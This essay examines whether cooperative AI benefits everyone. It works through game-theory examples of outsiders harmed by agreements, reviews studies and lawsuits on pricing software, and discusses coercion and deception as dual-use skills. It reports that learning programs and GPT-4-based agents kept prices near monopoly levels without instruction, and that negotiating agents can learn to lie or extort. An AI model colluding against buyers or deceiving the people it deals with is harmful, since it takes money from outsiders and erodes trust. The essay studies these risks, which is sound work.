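# Whose benefit counts when judging whether cooperative AI helps everyone

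## What does it mean to say that cooperative AI should benefit everyone?

Cooperative AI is research on artificial intelligence that helps people, organisations and machines achieve joint gains they would otherwise miss. The gains can be small, as when one self-driving car makes room for another in traffic, or very large, as when governments share early news of a disease outbreak. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed this research as a field of its own, and the field's main funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation, says the work should serve "the benefit of all". To see how much that phrase requires, we can start with an agreement between two people and then look at someone who has to live with its results.

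### An agreement between two people

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known example in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, that player loses 0.5 and the other gets 1.5.

Suppose the players are two farmers, Anna and Ben, whose fields drain into the same silted ditch. Payoffs are in hundreds of pounds. Each farmer can clear half of the ditch, which costs that farmer 2 in labour and gives each of them 1.5, because both fields drain better. If both clear their halves, each ends up with 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1. If only Anna clears hers, she gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, while Ben gets 1.5 at no cost.

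If Ben clears his half of the ditch, Anna gets 1.5 by staying at home and 1 by working. If Ben stays at home, she gets 0 by staying at home too and −0.5 by working. Either way, she is better off by 0.5 if she stays at home. The same is true for Ben, so the ditch stays silted and both get 0, although both could have had 1 by working. Talking it over does not help much, because each wants the other to believe a promise that neither has a reason to keep.

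Now suppose Ben can make a binding promise, perhaps in a contract that a court would enforce. He promises to clear his half if and only if Anna clears hers. This rules out the two outcomes in which only one of them works, so Anna gets 1 if she works and 0 if she stays at home. She therefore works, and so does Ben. An unconditional promise would be useless to him, because Anna would stay at home and get 1.5.

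A contract is only one way to secure cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues also mention physical constraints, costs sunk in advance, reputation and repeated dealings. Suppose the ditch silts up every year, and each farmer would stop helping for good once the other failed to help. Cheating then earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, while helping earns 1 every year. Helping pays as long as a farmer values next year's money at least a third as much as this year's. An advance in cooperative AI might be a software agent that negotiates such an arrangement, checks that the other side has done its half, or makes the promise binding where no court would enforce it. The skills involved, such as understanding others, communicating and making commitments, are called cooperative intelligence.

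Anna and Ben are in a mixed-motive situation, meaning that some of their interests align and others conflict. Both prefer a clear ditch to a silted one, but each would rather the other did the digging. Such situations are the norm. If two players have two options each and only the order of their preferences matters, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that the players share some interest in the overwhelming majority of them. Much of machine learning's fame had nonetheless come from games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which the players have no reason to cooperate. The new field was intended partly to redirect that effort toward situations where they do.

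The two farmers also form a cooperating set, the parties to a cooperative arrangement. For these two, moving from a silted ditch to a clear one is what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Whether a change qualifies depends on which two outcomes are compared. Moving from "only Anna clears" to "both clear" would not qualify, because Ben would drop from 1.5 to 1.

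### Someone downstream

Carol owns a house and garden further down the ditch. She has no part in the farmers' contract. The silt has so far held the water back, and each half of the ditch that the farmers clear sends more water into her garden. She is an outsider, someone who is affected by an arrangement but is not in the cooperating set. The table shows her losses beside the farmers' payoffs in two versions of the story. She loses 0.5 for each cleared half in one version and 1.5 in the other.

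| Outcome | Anna | Ben | Carol, mild flooding | Total, mild | Carol, severe flooding | Total, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clears | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Anna clears | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Both clear | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

The farmers' own figures are the same in both versions, and so, as far as the two of them can tell, is the case for Ben's promise. But once Carol counts, their agreement is not a Pareto improvement in either version. With mild flooding, she loses 1 while the three together gain 1. With severe flooding, she loses 3, which is more than the farmers gain between them, so the three would have been better off in total if Anna and Ben had never learned to trust each other. If the silted ditch used to flood the lane to Carol's house, however, the agreement helps her too, without her doing any of the work. Nobody could tell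 from the farmers' payoffs alone which of these cases applied.

If the flooding is mild, Anna and Ben could ensure that nobody ends up worse off by each paying Carol 0.5. This would cover her loss and leave each of them 0.5 ahead, but nothing in the conditional promise gives them a reason to pay. If the flooding is severe, they cannot fully compensate her, because their joint gain of 2 is less than her loss of 3.

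We should expect cases like Carol's, where two parties cooperate and a third loses. Dafoe and colleagues, arguing that chances to cooperate are everywhere, observe that a third player will usually give at least one pair an opportunity to cooperate, "if only against the third player". The flooding of Carol's garden is a side effect, but in other arrangements the gain comes from the outsider's loss, as when sellers agree to keep their prices up.

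### Where the aim comes from

Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, wrote the 2020 agenda with colleagues who were mostly at the AI company DeepMind, for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. To give the field a precise scope, they defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wrote that this problem is "relatively well defined and unambiguous" for any given situation and set of agents. But the answer depends on who is in the set. Clearing the ditch is best for Anna and Ben, but once Carol is included, the answer depends on the flooding. The definition leaves open which set a researcher should start from. Dafoe and colleagues did list exclusion and coercion among the possible downsides of cooperative skill, and they asked for research on how to direct it towards human welfare.

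A commentary in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground", followed in May 2021. Dafoe wrote it with Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. According to the University of Waterloo's summary, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), they argue that AI needs a science of cooperation that prioritises "mutually beneficial joint action". They also argue that AI researchers will have to work with psychologists, lawyers, economists and others to develop systems that align fairly with human intentions, preferences and values. Read strictly, mutual benefit means benefit to those who act together. The word "fairly" suggests something wider, but the summary does not explain what.

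The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, whose mission was to support research that would improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all of humanity". The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that said its concern was the quality of life of future generations, made an initial commitment of 15 million dollars. The foundation now names Macroscopic Ventures as the donor. Three of the commentary's six authors, Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz, were among the foundation's five founding trustees, and a fourth, Graepel, joined the board later.

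The Cooperative AI Foundation later changed that wording. Its early pages use both "all humanity" and "all of humanity". Lewis Hammond still used "all humanity" in the summer of 2022, when he advertised for a chief operating officer on the Effective Altruism Forum (*All of Lewis Hammond's Comments + Replies*). The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023) has "for the benefit of all", so the wording changed between mid-2022 and the completion of that report. The foundation has kept "for the benefit of all" since then, and its 2026 advertisement for a chief executive even uses the phrase to describe the mission of 2021.

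None of these documents contains a reason for the change. Read literally, "all" could include animals or AI systems, while "all humanity" could not, but the edit is weak evidence that the foundation's concern has widened. Its explanation of the phrase hardly changed. The foundation calls the benefit of all humanity its "fundamental concern" in the older version and uses the same words for the benefit of all in the newer one. The rest of the sentence is identical: "not all advances in Cooperative AI may be beneficial for everyone", so different perspectives and values have to be taken into account. The Cooperative AI Foundation also still uses the word "humanity". In the same report on 2023, it describes its vision as a future in which humanity has a strong understanding of cooperative intelligence.

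The Cooperative AI Foundation has two goals, more cooperative intelligence and the benefit of all, and it concedes that achieving the first may not achieve the second. Its strategy for 2024 says that it seeks to understand and "control" cooperation among AI systems, rather than "encourage" it, because such cooperation might sometimes be undesirable. *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, the Charity Commission's entry in the register of charities for England and Wales, states that the foundation exists to advance education and research "for the public benefit" and to protect the safety and health of the public. Taken literally, the benefit of all is a stricter standard than public benefit, because something can benefit the public without benefiting every member of it.

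### A party's view and a planner's view

Researchers can approach the ditch from two standpoints, which Dafoe and colleagues call the individual perspective and the planner perspective. From the individual perspective, the task is to help one party achieve its goals when other parties are involved. An AI assistant negotiating for Anna would aim first for Ben to clear his half while she stays at home. Because Ben's promise is conditional, it would settle for 1. It would consider Carol's garden only if Anna cared about it or Carol could make trouble.

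The planner perspective aims to promote some notion of social welfare for a whole population, usually by changing rules, institutions or incentives. "Planner" here means a point of view, and the person taking it need not be an official with powers. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of road traffic. Someone might work out which congestion charge does most for human welfare, or design a navigation app that steers many drivers onto better routes than they would have chosen separately, and that each driver has a reason to follow.

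A planner first has to choose a population, so the planner's view is not automatically the view of everyone. If the population is Anna and Ben, clearing the ditch is the best choice, with a total of 2. If it also includes Carol, clearing is still best when the flooding is mild, with a total of 1, but not when it is severe. Similarly, an app may shorten every driver's journey by sending drivers down a quiet street, and the calculation includes the people who live there only if the designer adds them.

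The planner also needs a notion of welfare, which Dafoe and colleagues leave open when they write of "some notion". Two planners who count the same three people can therefore disagree about the agreement. If the flooding is mild, a planner who adds up gains and losses will approve of it, but a planner who refuses to let anyone end up worse off will reject it unless the farmers pay Carol.

The two views still depend on each other. A planner who does not understand what Anna and Ben want will design rules that they evade, and a very capable negotiator will sometimes do best by asking what would be good for the whole group. Dafoe and colleagues cite UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld's advice that everyone who works in international relations should "speak for the world". An AI agent could perhaps learn that habit, but whoever trains it will still have to specify who that world includes.

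### Three questions inside the aim

The claim that cooperative AI should benefit everyone raises three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

One question is who is affected. In the example it is Carol, who is easy to identify. But an arrangement between governments, or between millions of AI agents that trade with each other, can affect people who never hear of it, including people not yet born.

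Another question is what counts as a benefit. The table measures everything in money, which makes the sums easy but may miss what matters. If Carol's mother planted the garden, Carol might accept 100 pounds for the damage and still feel that she has lost something. Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI in a way that takes the parties' basic preferences as given, but they also note that people may not be adequately aware of their own preferences. A system that gives all three people exactly what they said they wanted may therefore help each of them less than it seems to.

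The last is who decides. Under the contract, Anna and Ben do. A court or a drainage board could overrule them, or Carol could have a veto. In research, funders often decide. At the Cooperative AI Foundation, as of its report on 2023, the trustees decide on grants above 200,000 pounds and the executive team decides on smaller ones. The foundation commits to taking different perspectives and values into account, but that alone doesn't determine whose judgement prevails when those perspectives conflict. Giving everyone a say wouldn't be enough either. If the three neighbours voted, Carol could explain what the garden means to her and still be outvoted two to one.

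## How can better cooperation leave some people worse off?

Carol's garden floods because Anna and Ben have found a way to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues expected progress in cooperative AI to cause some losses of this kind. Parties who work together better may do so at the expense of outsiders. The skills that make someone a good partner also help them threaten and deceive. And cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry, so researchers may struggle to develop it without developing those too. Dafoe and colleagues still hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, but they consider it an open question when the harms are greater.

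### People outside the agreement

Dafoe and colleagues mention criminals as one group whose cooperation can harm outsiders. Criminals cannot take a dishonest supplier to court, but cryptocurrencies and the reputation systems of darkweb markets give them other reasons to trust each other, much as an enforceable contract did for Anna and Ben. People may also work together to take value from the rest of society without producing more, which economists call rent-seeking. Manufacturers campaigning together for a tariff on foreign goods are a typical example. A country that becomes more united may also become more dangerous to rival countries.

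Collusion is cooperation that is undesirable because it harms outsiders or defeats useful competition. Competition is often useful because it motivates people, reveals private information and directs resources to those who can use them best. Dafoe and colleagues point out that productive societies therefore forbid some cooperation, such as students sharing exam answers or firms fixing prices. Students who share answers might not take anything from a particular person, but employers can no longer tell from the results who knows the subject.

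### When sellers stop competing

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost 10 a unit to make. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold each week. The most eager buyer would pay almost 100, the next slightly less, and so on, so at a price of 10, buyers take 90 units a week.

If the sellers compete, whoever charges more than 10 can lose every customer to the other, so the price falls to 10 and the sellers make no profit. The buyers gain the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay, which economists call consumer surplus. On a graph, this is a triangle with a base and height of 90, so it comes to ½ × 90 × 90 = 4,050.

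If the sellers coordinate, they choose the price that maximises their joint profit, (P − 10)(100 − P). Profit is zero at prices of 10 and 100 and highest halfway between them, at 55. They sell 45 units at a margin of 45 each and earn 2,025. The buyers' surplus falls to ½ × 45 × 45 = 1,012.5.

| | Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete | 10 | 90 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |
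| Sellers coordinate | 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
| Change | +45 | −45 | +2,025 | −3,037.5 | −1,012.5 |

The buyers lose 3,037.5. Of this, 2,025 goes to the sellers as profit. The other 1,012.5 goes to nobody, because it is the surplus from 45 units that buyers no longer buy, even though they value them at more than they cost to make. Like Carol when the flooding is severe, the buyers could not be fully compensated even if the sellers gave them the whole profit. The exact proportions depend on the straight demand line and the constant unit cost. The comparison would also be less stark if the sellers had a factory to pay for, because a price of 10 would then drive them out of business.

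The sellers face much the same problem as the farmers. If they share the market equally at a price of 55, each earns 1,012.5. If one cuts the price to 54, that seller gets the whole market of 46 units at a margin of 44 and earns 2,024, so each is tempted to undercut the other. Dealing with each other repeatedly can remove the temptation, as it did at the ditch. Suppose both know that after any price cut they will compete at 10 for good. Cheating then earns about 2,025 once and nothing afterwards, while keeping to 55 earns 1,012.5 every week. Keeping to 55 is worth at least as much as cheating if a seller values next week's money at least half as much as this week's.

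Faster reactions make this easier. A seller who can undercut a rival for a year before the rival notices has a good reason to do it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains that software which quickly detects and answers a price cut leaves very little time to profit from it. Watching what the other party does and responding reliably are cooperative skills, and here they keep the price at 55.

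### What happens when software sets the prices

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs could reach high prices without being told to collude. The programs used Q-learning, finding out by trial and error how much each action tends to earn. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) describe how these programs learned to answer price cuts with punishments that faded over several periods. They add that firms might not adopt such programs because the programs need a long and costly period of training and competitors can easily exploit them.

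Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how German petrol stations' margins changed after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017.

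Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, so simply comparing the two groups could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of adoption from the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which they used as a proxy for a decision by its headquarters. Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none had.

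The software did not raise margins at isolated stations, which suggests that it weakened competition rather than merely helping stations judge how much drivers would pay. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, add that in markets where every station adopted the software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but not more likely to follow a price rise. Such matching discourages price cuts, because a station has little to gain from a cut it expects its neighbour to match.

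Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, take the German results as strong evidence that the programs adapted their strategies to collude. They cite a 2020 working paper that found increases of 28 per cent in two-station markets and 9 per cent at stations with competitors. Clark and Ershov are more cautious because they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the petrol brands or software firms. No one outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations used the same program, which could coordinate its users directly, or different programs that had adjusted to each other.

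Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, do not need the long training that Q-learning does. Fish and colleagues gave each of two simulated firms a pricing agent based on GPT-4. In every period, each agent received its costs, a record of up to 100 earlier periods with both firms' prices, and notes it had written to itself, and then set a price. The agents could communicate only through their prices. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

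The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, each in 21 runs of 300 periods. One version repeated the emphasis on profit. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the version that stressed profit, and total profits were close to those of a monopoly. A merchant choosing between the two would have little reason to suspect that the wording could cost customers money.

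To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for mentions of price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned one, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Because these sentences were too few to show much by themselves, the researchers returned to early points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set a higher price than it had originally, so the text affected its behaviour.

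Fish and colleagues found this result with a model from 2023 and again in February 2026, when they used GPT-5.2 to repeat the version that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. That is about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, though profit went only a little over 40 per cent of the way. In another test, the instructions said that early profit is always better than late profit. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should find high prices harder to sustain, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. This is a weak test of the theory because the instructions did not specify how much less the future mattered.

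Whether language-model agents keep prices high can depend on how they are set up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested them in markets like the one in the table above, where goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a price every period from a raw record, including the competitor's prices, could keep prices high. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the competing agents instead revised their plans only every 25 or 50 periods, worked from a summary of the record, and chose a range of prices with a probability for each. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the differences that affected prices.

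The laboratory studies use small, simplified markets, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out many real-world complexities. Together, the laboratory and petrol station findings make it plausible that ordinary profit-seeking software can harm buyers without anyone intending it, but they do not show how common this is.

### The RealPage cases

The best-known legal dispute over pricing software involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software helps landlords set rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software had enabled landlords to collude. Clark and Ershov compare the claims to "hub-and-spoke" collusion, in which competitors coordinate through a third party instead of talking to each other. The software would be the hub, because it collects data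 from many landlords and uses it to advise each of them.

Much of this litigation has now ended in settlements. In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina approved an agreement between RealPage and the US Department of Justice (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, RealPage must stop using confidential information to help landlords set rents, but did not have to admit wrongdoing.

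The renters' settlements are worth $359,925,000 before lawyers' fees and other costs. They cover people who paid rent on properties licensed to use the software at some point between October 2018 and November 2025. The federal court in Tennessee has approved them, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, though a legal expert she quotes doubts that this is the last word on algorithmic pricing. Some state and local governments have pursued their own claims. The District of Columbia agreed to settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords in September 2026, according to Monterose (2026), in *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*.

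A settlement does not establish that the software raised rents. The renters' own lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), stated in July that the defendants denied all the allegations and that the court had not decided who was right. The case also differs from the laboratory experiments, because the landlords allegedly conspired and exchanged sensitive information, while Fish and colleagues' agents saw only each other's prices. Still, the renters were outsiders to any arrangement among the landlords, and antitrust law gave them a way to claim compensation, which Carol does not have under the farmers' contract.

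### Skills that also work against people

Better cooperation can also harm a party to the bargain, because some capabilities that are useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion, deception or manipulation. These capabilities are called dual-use. Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as an attempt to get something from someone through threats or force.

Commitment is the clearest case. Ben's binding promise solved the Prisoner's Dilemma by ruling out staying at home while Anna worked. Now suppose the two of them have 100 pounds to divide. If they agree on a split, each gets the agreed share. If they don't, each gets their fallback, which is nothing. Anna announces that she will refuse anything under 90. Ben can ignore her and offer 50, because she would rather have 50 than nothing.

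But suppose Anna hands the negotiation to a software agent that cannot accept less than 90, and Ben can verify this. He can now have 10 or nothing, so he takes 10. Anna has also given up an option, accepting 50, and this earns her 40 more than an equal split would, all at Ben's expense. Both still do better than with no deal, so the outcome is a Pareto improvement on their fallback. Ben is worse off only compared with what he could have got if Anna had been unable to bind herself.

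If both of them can do this, each has a reason to commit first. If they both commit to 90 before either learns what the other has done, together they will demand 180 out of 100 and get nothing. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, treats such a "commitment race" as one of the dangers of better commitment skills.

The same skill can support an outright threat. Suppose blocking the ditch would cost Ben 20 pounds and Anna 80, and Ben demands 50 from her to leave it alone. If he has not bound himself to carry out the threat, she can refuse, because blocking the ditch would cost him 20 and gain him nothing. If he has bound himself, she loses 50 by paying and 80 by refusing, so she pays, and Ben doesn't have to block the ditch.

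A similar problem arises with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others want, know and believe. Suppose Ben owns a pump that is worth 40 pounds to him and 100 to Anna, so a sale would create a gain of 60 for them to share. If Anna's software agent thinks he would accept 30 and offers that, he refuses, and the gain is lost. A better agent works out from his behaviour that he needs at least 40, and the sale goes through. But that agent can also offer him only 41, which leaves Anna with 59 of the 60. An agent that understands what Ben believes can go further and invent the rival seller he is most likely to find credible. Dafoe and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that learns which messages others accept as honest also learns something about how to lie to them.

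The ditch example can also show the effect of sanctions. Each farmer gains 0.5, or 50 pounds, by staying at home, so a fine of more than 0.5 for staying at home would make both of them work. Now suppose Ben controls the fine, sets it at 3, and charges it unless Anna clears the whole ditch alone. Clearing it costs her 4 in labour and brings her 3 in better drainage, so she ends up with −1. If she does nothing, she pays the fine and ends up with −3. She therefore clears the ditch, and Ben gets 3 without doing any work. The joint total is 2, the same as when they shared the work.

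In all these cases, the skill is an ability to influence someone else's choices. The Cooperative AI Foundation teaches that essentially every capability of this sort can make things safer or more dangerous, depending on the circumstances, so the order in which researchers advance them matters. Judging by the numbers above, it also seems to matter a good deal who else has the skill. Anna's 90 depended on Ben being unable to make his own commitment in time, and Ben's 3 depended on no one else being able to impose a fine.

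### Cooperation that needs punishment and rivals

Dafoe and colleagues doubt that researchers can fully separate the helpful skills from the harmful ones. People often cooperate because they expect punishment if they don't. When Anna and Ben sign a contract that a court would enforce, each accepts a penalty for breaking it, so the other can rely on the promise. A ban on software that can penalize others would prevent Ben's extortion, but it would also prevent the modest fine that gets the ditch cleared.

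Coercion is not always bad for the person coerced. Dafoe and colleagues mention parents who physically stop a child from running into the road, and the common view that a working state needs a monopoly on violence. In both examples, we usually trust the power because of who holds it and the limits on its use. An AI agent with the same power would need similar limits, and we could not judge whether it had them from its technical ability to punish.

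Dafoe and colleagues think it plausible that competition between groups drove the great advances of cooperation in biological and cultural evolution. Such competition may also be a good way to train AI agents, because opponents who improve together keep giving each other harder problems. But if a developer trains teams of agents by having them compete, the agents learn to share information and divide tasks with their teammates because doing so helps them defeat another team. The developer could not assume that they would treat an outsider as anything but an opponent.

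In a market, buyers benefit when sellers compete. Sellers who expect to be punished for cutting prices stop competing and keep prices high, just as farmers who expect to be punished for shirking do their share of the digging.

### Why no technical test separates cooperation from collusion

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, there is "not really any clear-cut technical distinction" between cooperation and collusion. The parties' own behaviour and payoffs don't provide one. Among both the farmers and the sellers, each party would gain by cheating once but refrains because cheating would end a profitable arrangement. A benchmark that scored AI agents on their joint payoff would rate both pairs highly. The two cases differ in their effects on Carol and the buyers, whose payoffs the benchmark would not record.

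Communication is a more promising sign of harmful cooperation, and competition law relies on it heavily. Clark and Ershov explain that authorities look for explicit communication because they can rarely be certain that collusion caused a high price. But communication is part of most cooperation, good or bad, and Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices without communicating. Hammond and colleagues add that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may break down for AI agents, whose communication can look very different from ours. Two agents may also coordinate without communicating because their common origin makes them behave alike.

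Intent does not work much better. Hammond and colleagues note that it is hard to say that a simple trading program intends to collude. Fish and colleagues describe how several honest merchants could each use a language model to set prices, ask it whether it would collude, receive a reassuring answer and still end up overcharging their customers. One of Bichler and colleagues' comparison programs learned only from its own profits and did not use the other seller's prices. When two copies of it competed, the price stayed near the top of the permitted range, so buyers paid a high price even though there was no plan to collude.

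Secrecy also fails as a test for collusion, although definitions often include it. German petrol stations have to disclose their prices, and Clark and Ershov warn that pricing programs can use these disclosures to monitor competitors perfectly.

A regulator could instead test a pricing program in a simulated market before anyone uses it, as Clark and Ershov suggest, and flag it if it responds to price cuts with a strategy that keeps prices high. This might work well, but only because the regulator has already decided that sellers should compete. In the ditch example, the same test would flag the farmers because each threatens to stop work if the other does. Comparing prices with the competitive level has the same limit. It is useful because it indirectly measures what happens to buyers. For other kinds of cooperation, someone would have to work out who the outsiders are and how to tell whether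 they are losing.

Whether cooperation is good therefore depends on who is harmed. Suppose the two sellers agreed to stop using a cheap ingredient that makes some buyers ill. Each would be tempted to go back to it, and they might need the same monitoring and threat of retaliation that they needed to keep the price at 55, but this time the buyers could benefit.

However, harm to an outsider is not enough to condemn an agreement. When police forces in two countries share information about a smuggling ring, the smugglers are worse off, but few people would call that collusion. If Anna and Ben use their better-drained fields to grow cheaper vegetables, a third farmer may lose customers, as sellers do whenever a competitor cuts prices. We usually accept that loss, partly because shoppers gain from the lower prices, but it seems that Anna and Ben should answer for flooding Carol's garden.

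## Do widespread gains in cooperative ability help people on the whole?

Dafoe and colleagues propose that "large and broadly distributed" gains in cooperative skill "tend to" improve welfare across society "on net". They call this the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial".

This wording allows for a good deal of harm. "Tend to" means there can be exceptions, and "on net" means some people can lose if others gain enough. The hypothesis also doesn't cover small improvements, or large ones that reach only a few people or companies. Dafoe and colleagues offer it as a baseline for research and support it with two theoretical arguments and one historical argument.

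### The gain to those who cooperate

Better cooperation helps the people who cooperate, by definition. Dafoe and colleagues call this the first-order effect and treat harm to outsiders as a second-order effect. They think it plausible that if many people become better at cooperating, the benefits will often outweigh the harms in total, but they say this depends on the social context and the kind of skill.

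A second-order effect can still be larger than the first-order one. When the two sellers coordinated their prices, they gained 2,025 a week and their buyers lost 3,037.5. The argument therefore relies heavily on gains in cooperative ability being "broadly distributed", because outsiders who also become better at cooperating may be able to strike a bargain of their own.

Suppose Carol can make binding contracts too. If clearing the ditch causes severe flooding, she loses 3 and the farmers gain 2 between them. She could pay them 2.5 to leave it silted, and all three would do better than if the farmers cleared it. The total for the three would be 0 instead of −1. If the flooding is mild, she loses only 1, which is less than the farmers would need to be paid to leave the ditch alone, so they clear it and the total is 1. Once all three can bargain, the total never falls below its starting level.

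Carol, however, is worse off than at the start in both versions. In the severe one, she pays 250 pounds for a dry garden she used to have for free. The farmers might even threaten to clear a ditch they had no wish to clear, just to get her to pay them not to.

The buyers are in a harder position than Carol. In principle, they could pay the sellers 2,500 a week to compete and still be better off. But dozens of buyers would have to agree on who pays what, and each would rather the others paid. Two sellers need much less cooperative skill to keep a price high, so improving everyone's skill equally could help the sellers long before it helped the buyers. A software agent that negotiated for all the buyers at once might change this.

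### Whether equal gains in coercion cancel out

Research on cooperation may also make people better at coercion. Dafoe and colleagues hope that gains in coercive ability will largely cancel out if everyone makes them, much as two chess players who train together remain evenly matched. Gains in cooperative ability should instead reinforce each other. For example, Ben benefits if Anna learns to make promises he can rely on, so he has a reason to help her learn.

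We can test the cancelling argument with a dispute over a strip of land worth 100 pounds. Anna and Ben both claim it, and each hires lawyers. In a standard model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, Anna's chance of winning is

xʳ / (xʳ + yʳ)

where x is what she spends, y is what Ben spends, and r measures how decisive the spending is. If r is 0, the result is a coin toss. If r is 1, a side that spends twice as much as the other wins two times out of three. If r is 1.5, it wins about 74 per cent of the time.

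If r is 1 and both spend £25, each has an even chance of winning. One more pound would raise Anna's chance by about one percentage point, which is worth £1 to her, so she has no reason to spend more or less, and neither does Ben. On average, each wins land worth £50 and spends £25, so together they spend half the land's value on lawyers.

Now suppose better legal software makes every pound twice as effective for both sides. The formula becomes 2x / (2x + 2y), and the twos cancel, so its value doesn't change. Dafoe and colleagues seem to have this case in mind.

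But the software might also leave less to luck, for example by finding every relevant document. Suppose r rises to 1.5. When both sides spend £25, an extra pound now raises a side's chance of winning by 1.5 percentage points, so both spend more. They stop at £37.50, where an extra pound again adds only one point. In general, each side spends r × 100 / 4, as long as r is no higher than 2.

| Change | Each side spends | Total spent | Anna's chance | Anna expects | Ben expects |
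|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (r = 1) | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Both become twice as effective | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| Only Anna becomes twice as effective | 22.2 | 44.4 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| The contest becomes more decisive (r = 1.5) | 37.5 | 75 | 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 |

When r rises, neither side gains on the other, but the total waste goes from 50 to 75. If r reached 2, they would spend the entire value of the land. Spreading the skill evenly protects Ben from the loss he suffers when only Anna improves, but the fight still becomes more expensive for both of them. The chess comparison leaves out this expense because it concerns only who wins.

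We cannot tell from the model whether better AI would mostly make effort more effective or make contests more decisive. But some equal gains clearly do not cancel out. When Anna and Ben could both bind themselves to demand 90 pounds out of 100, they were evenly matched and both got nothing.

Dafoe and colleagues consider their argument strongest for coercion that transfers wealth without destroying anything. The dispute over the land is of that kind, and the costs still rise, so the argument probably needs a stricter limit. For destructive abilities, they rely on deterrence. They argue that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because leaders who have them have become much more careful with each other. That may be true so far, but about eighty years without a war fought with nuclear weapons between nuclear-armed states is weak evidence about a rare event, and one failure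 could do more harm than deterrence had prevented.

### What the growth of larger groups can tell us

The argument from history is that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rival ones. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and some animals came to live in colonies. Among humans, tribes gave way to cities, then to states, and eventually to globalisation. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that better cooperative skills will plausibly favour larger, more inclusive and more widely beneficial cooperation.

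An effective group can still be bad for its neighbours, and the groups that survive may be a biased sample. If the people of 100 villages became better at organising themselves, they might all form a federation and grow rich from trade, or ten villages might unite and drive out the people of the other ninety. In either case, a later visitor would find one large, thriving group, and would not meet anyone who had been driven out. To tell the two histories apart, we would need to know what happened to those who lost and how many large groups collapsed. Dafoe and colleagues think that rivalry between groups plausibly drove these transitions, so the second history is hard to dismiss.

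There is also evidence that widespread cooperation can help a destructive movement grow. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, counted clubs and associations in 229 German towns and cities in the 1920s and compared them with records of people joining the Nazi Party. Between January 1925 and January 1933, the rate of joining was 27 per cent higher in places with an above-median number of clubs per inhabitant, at about 35 people per thousand compared with about 28 elsewhere. Party membership in turn predicted votes for the party.

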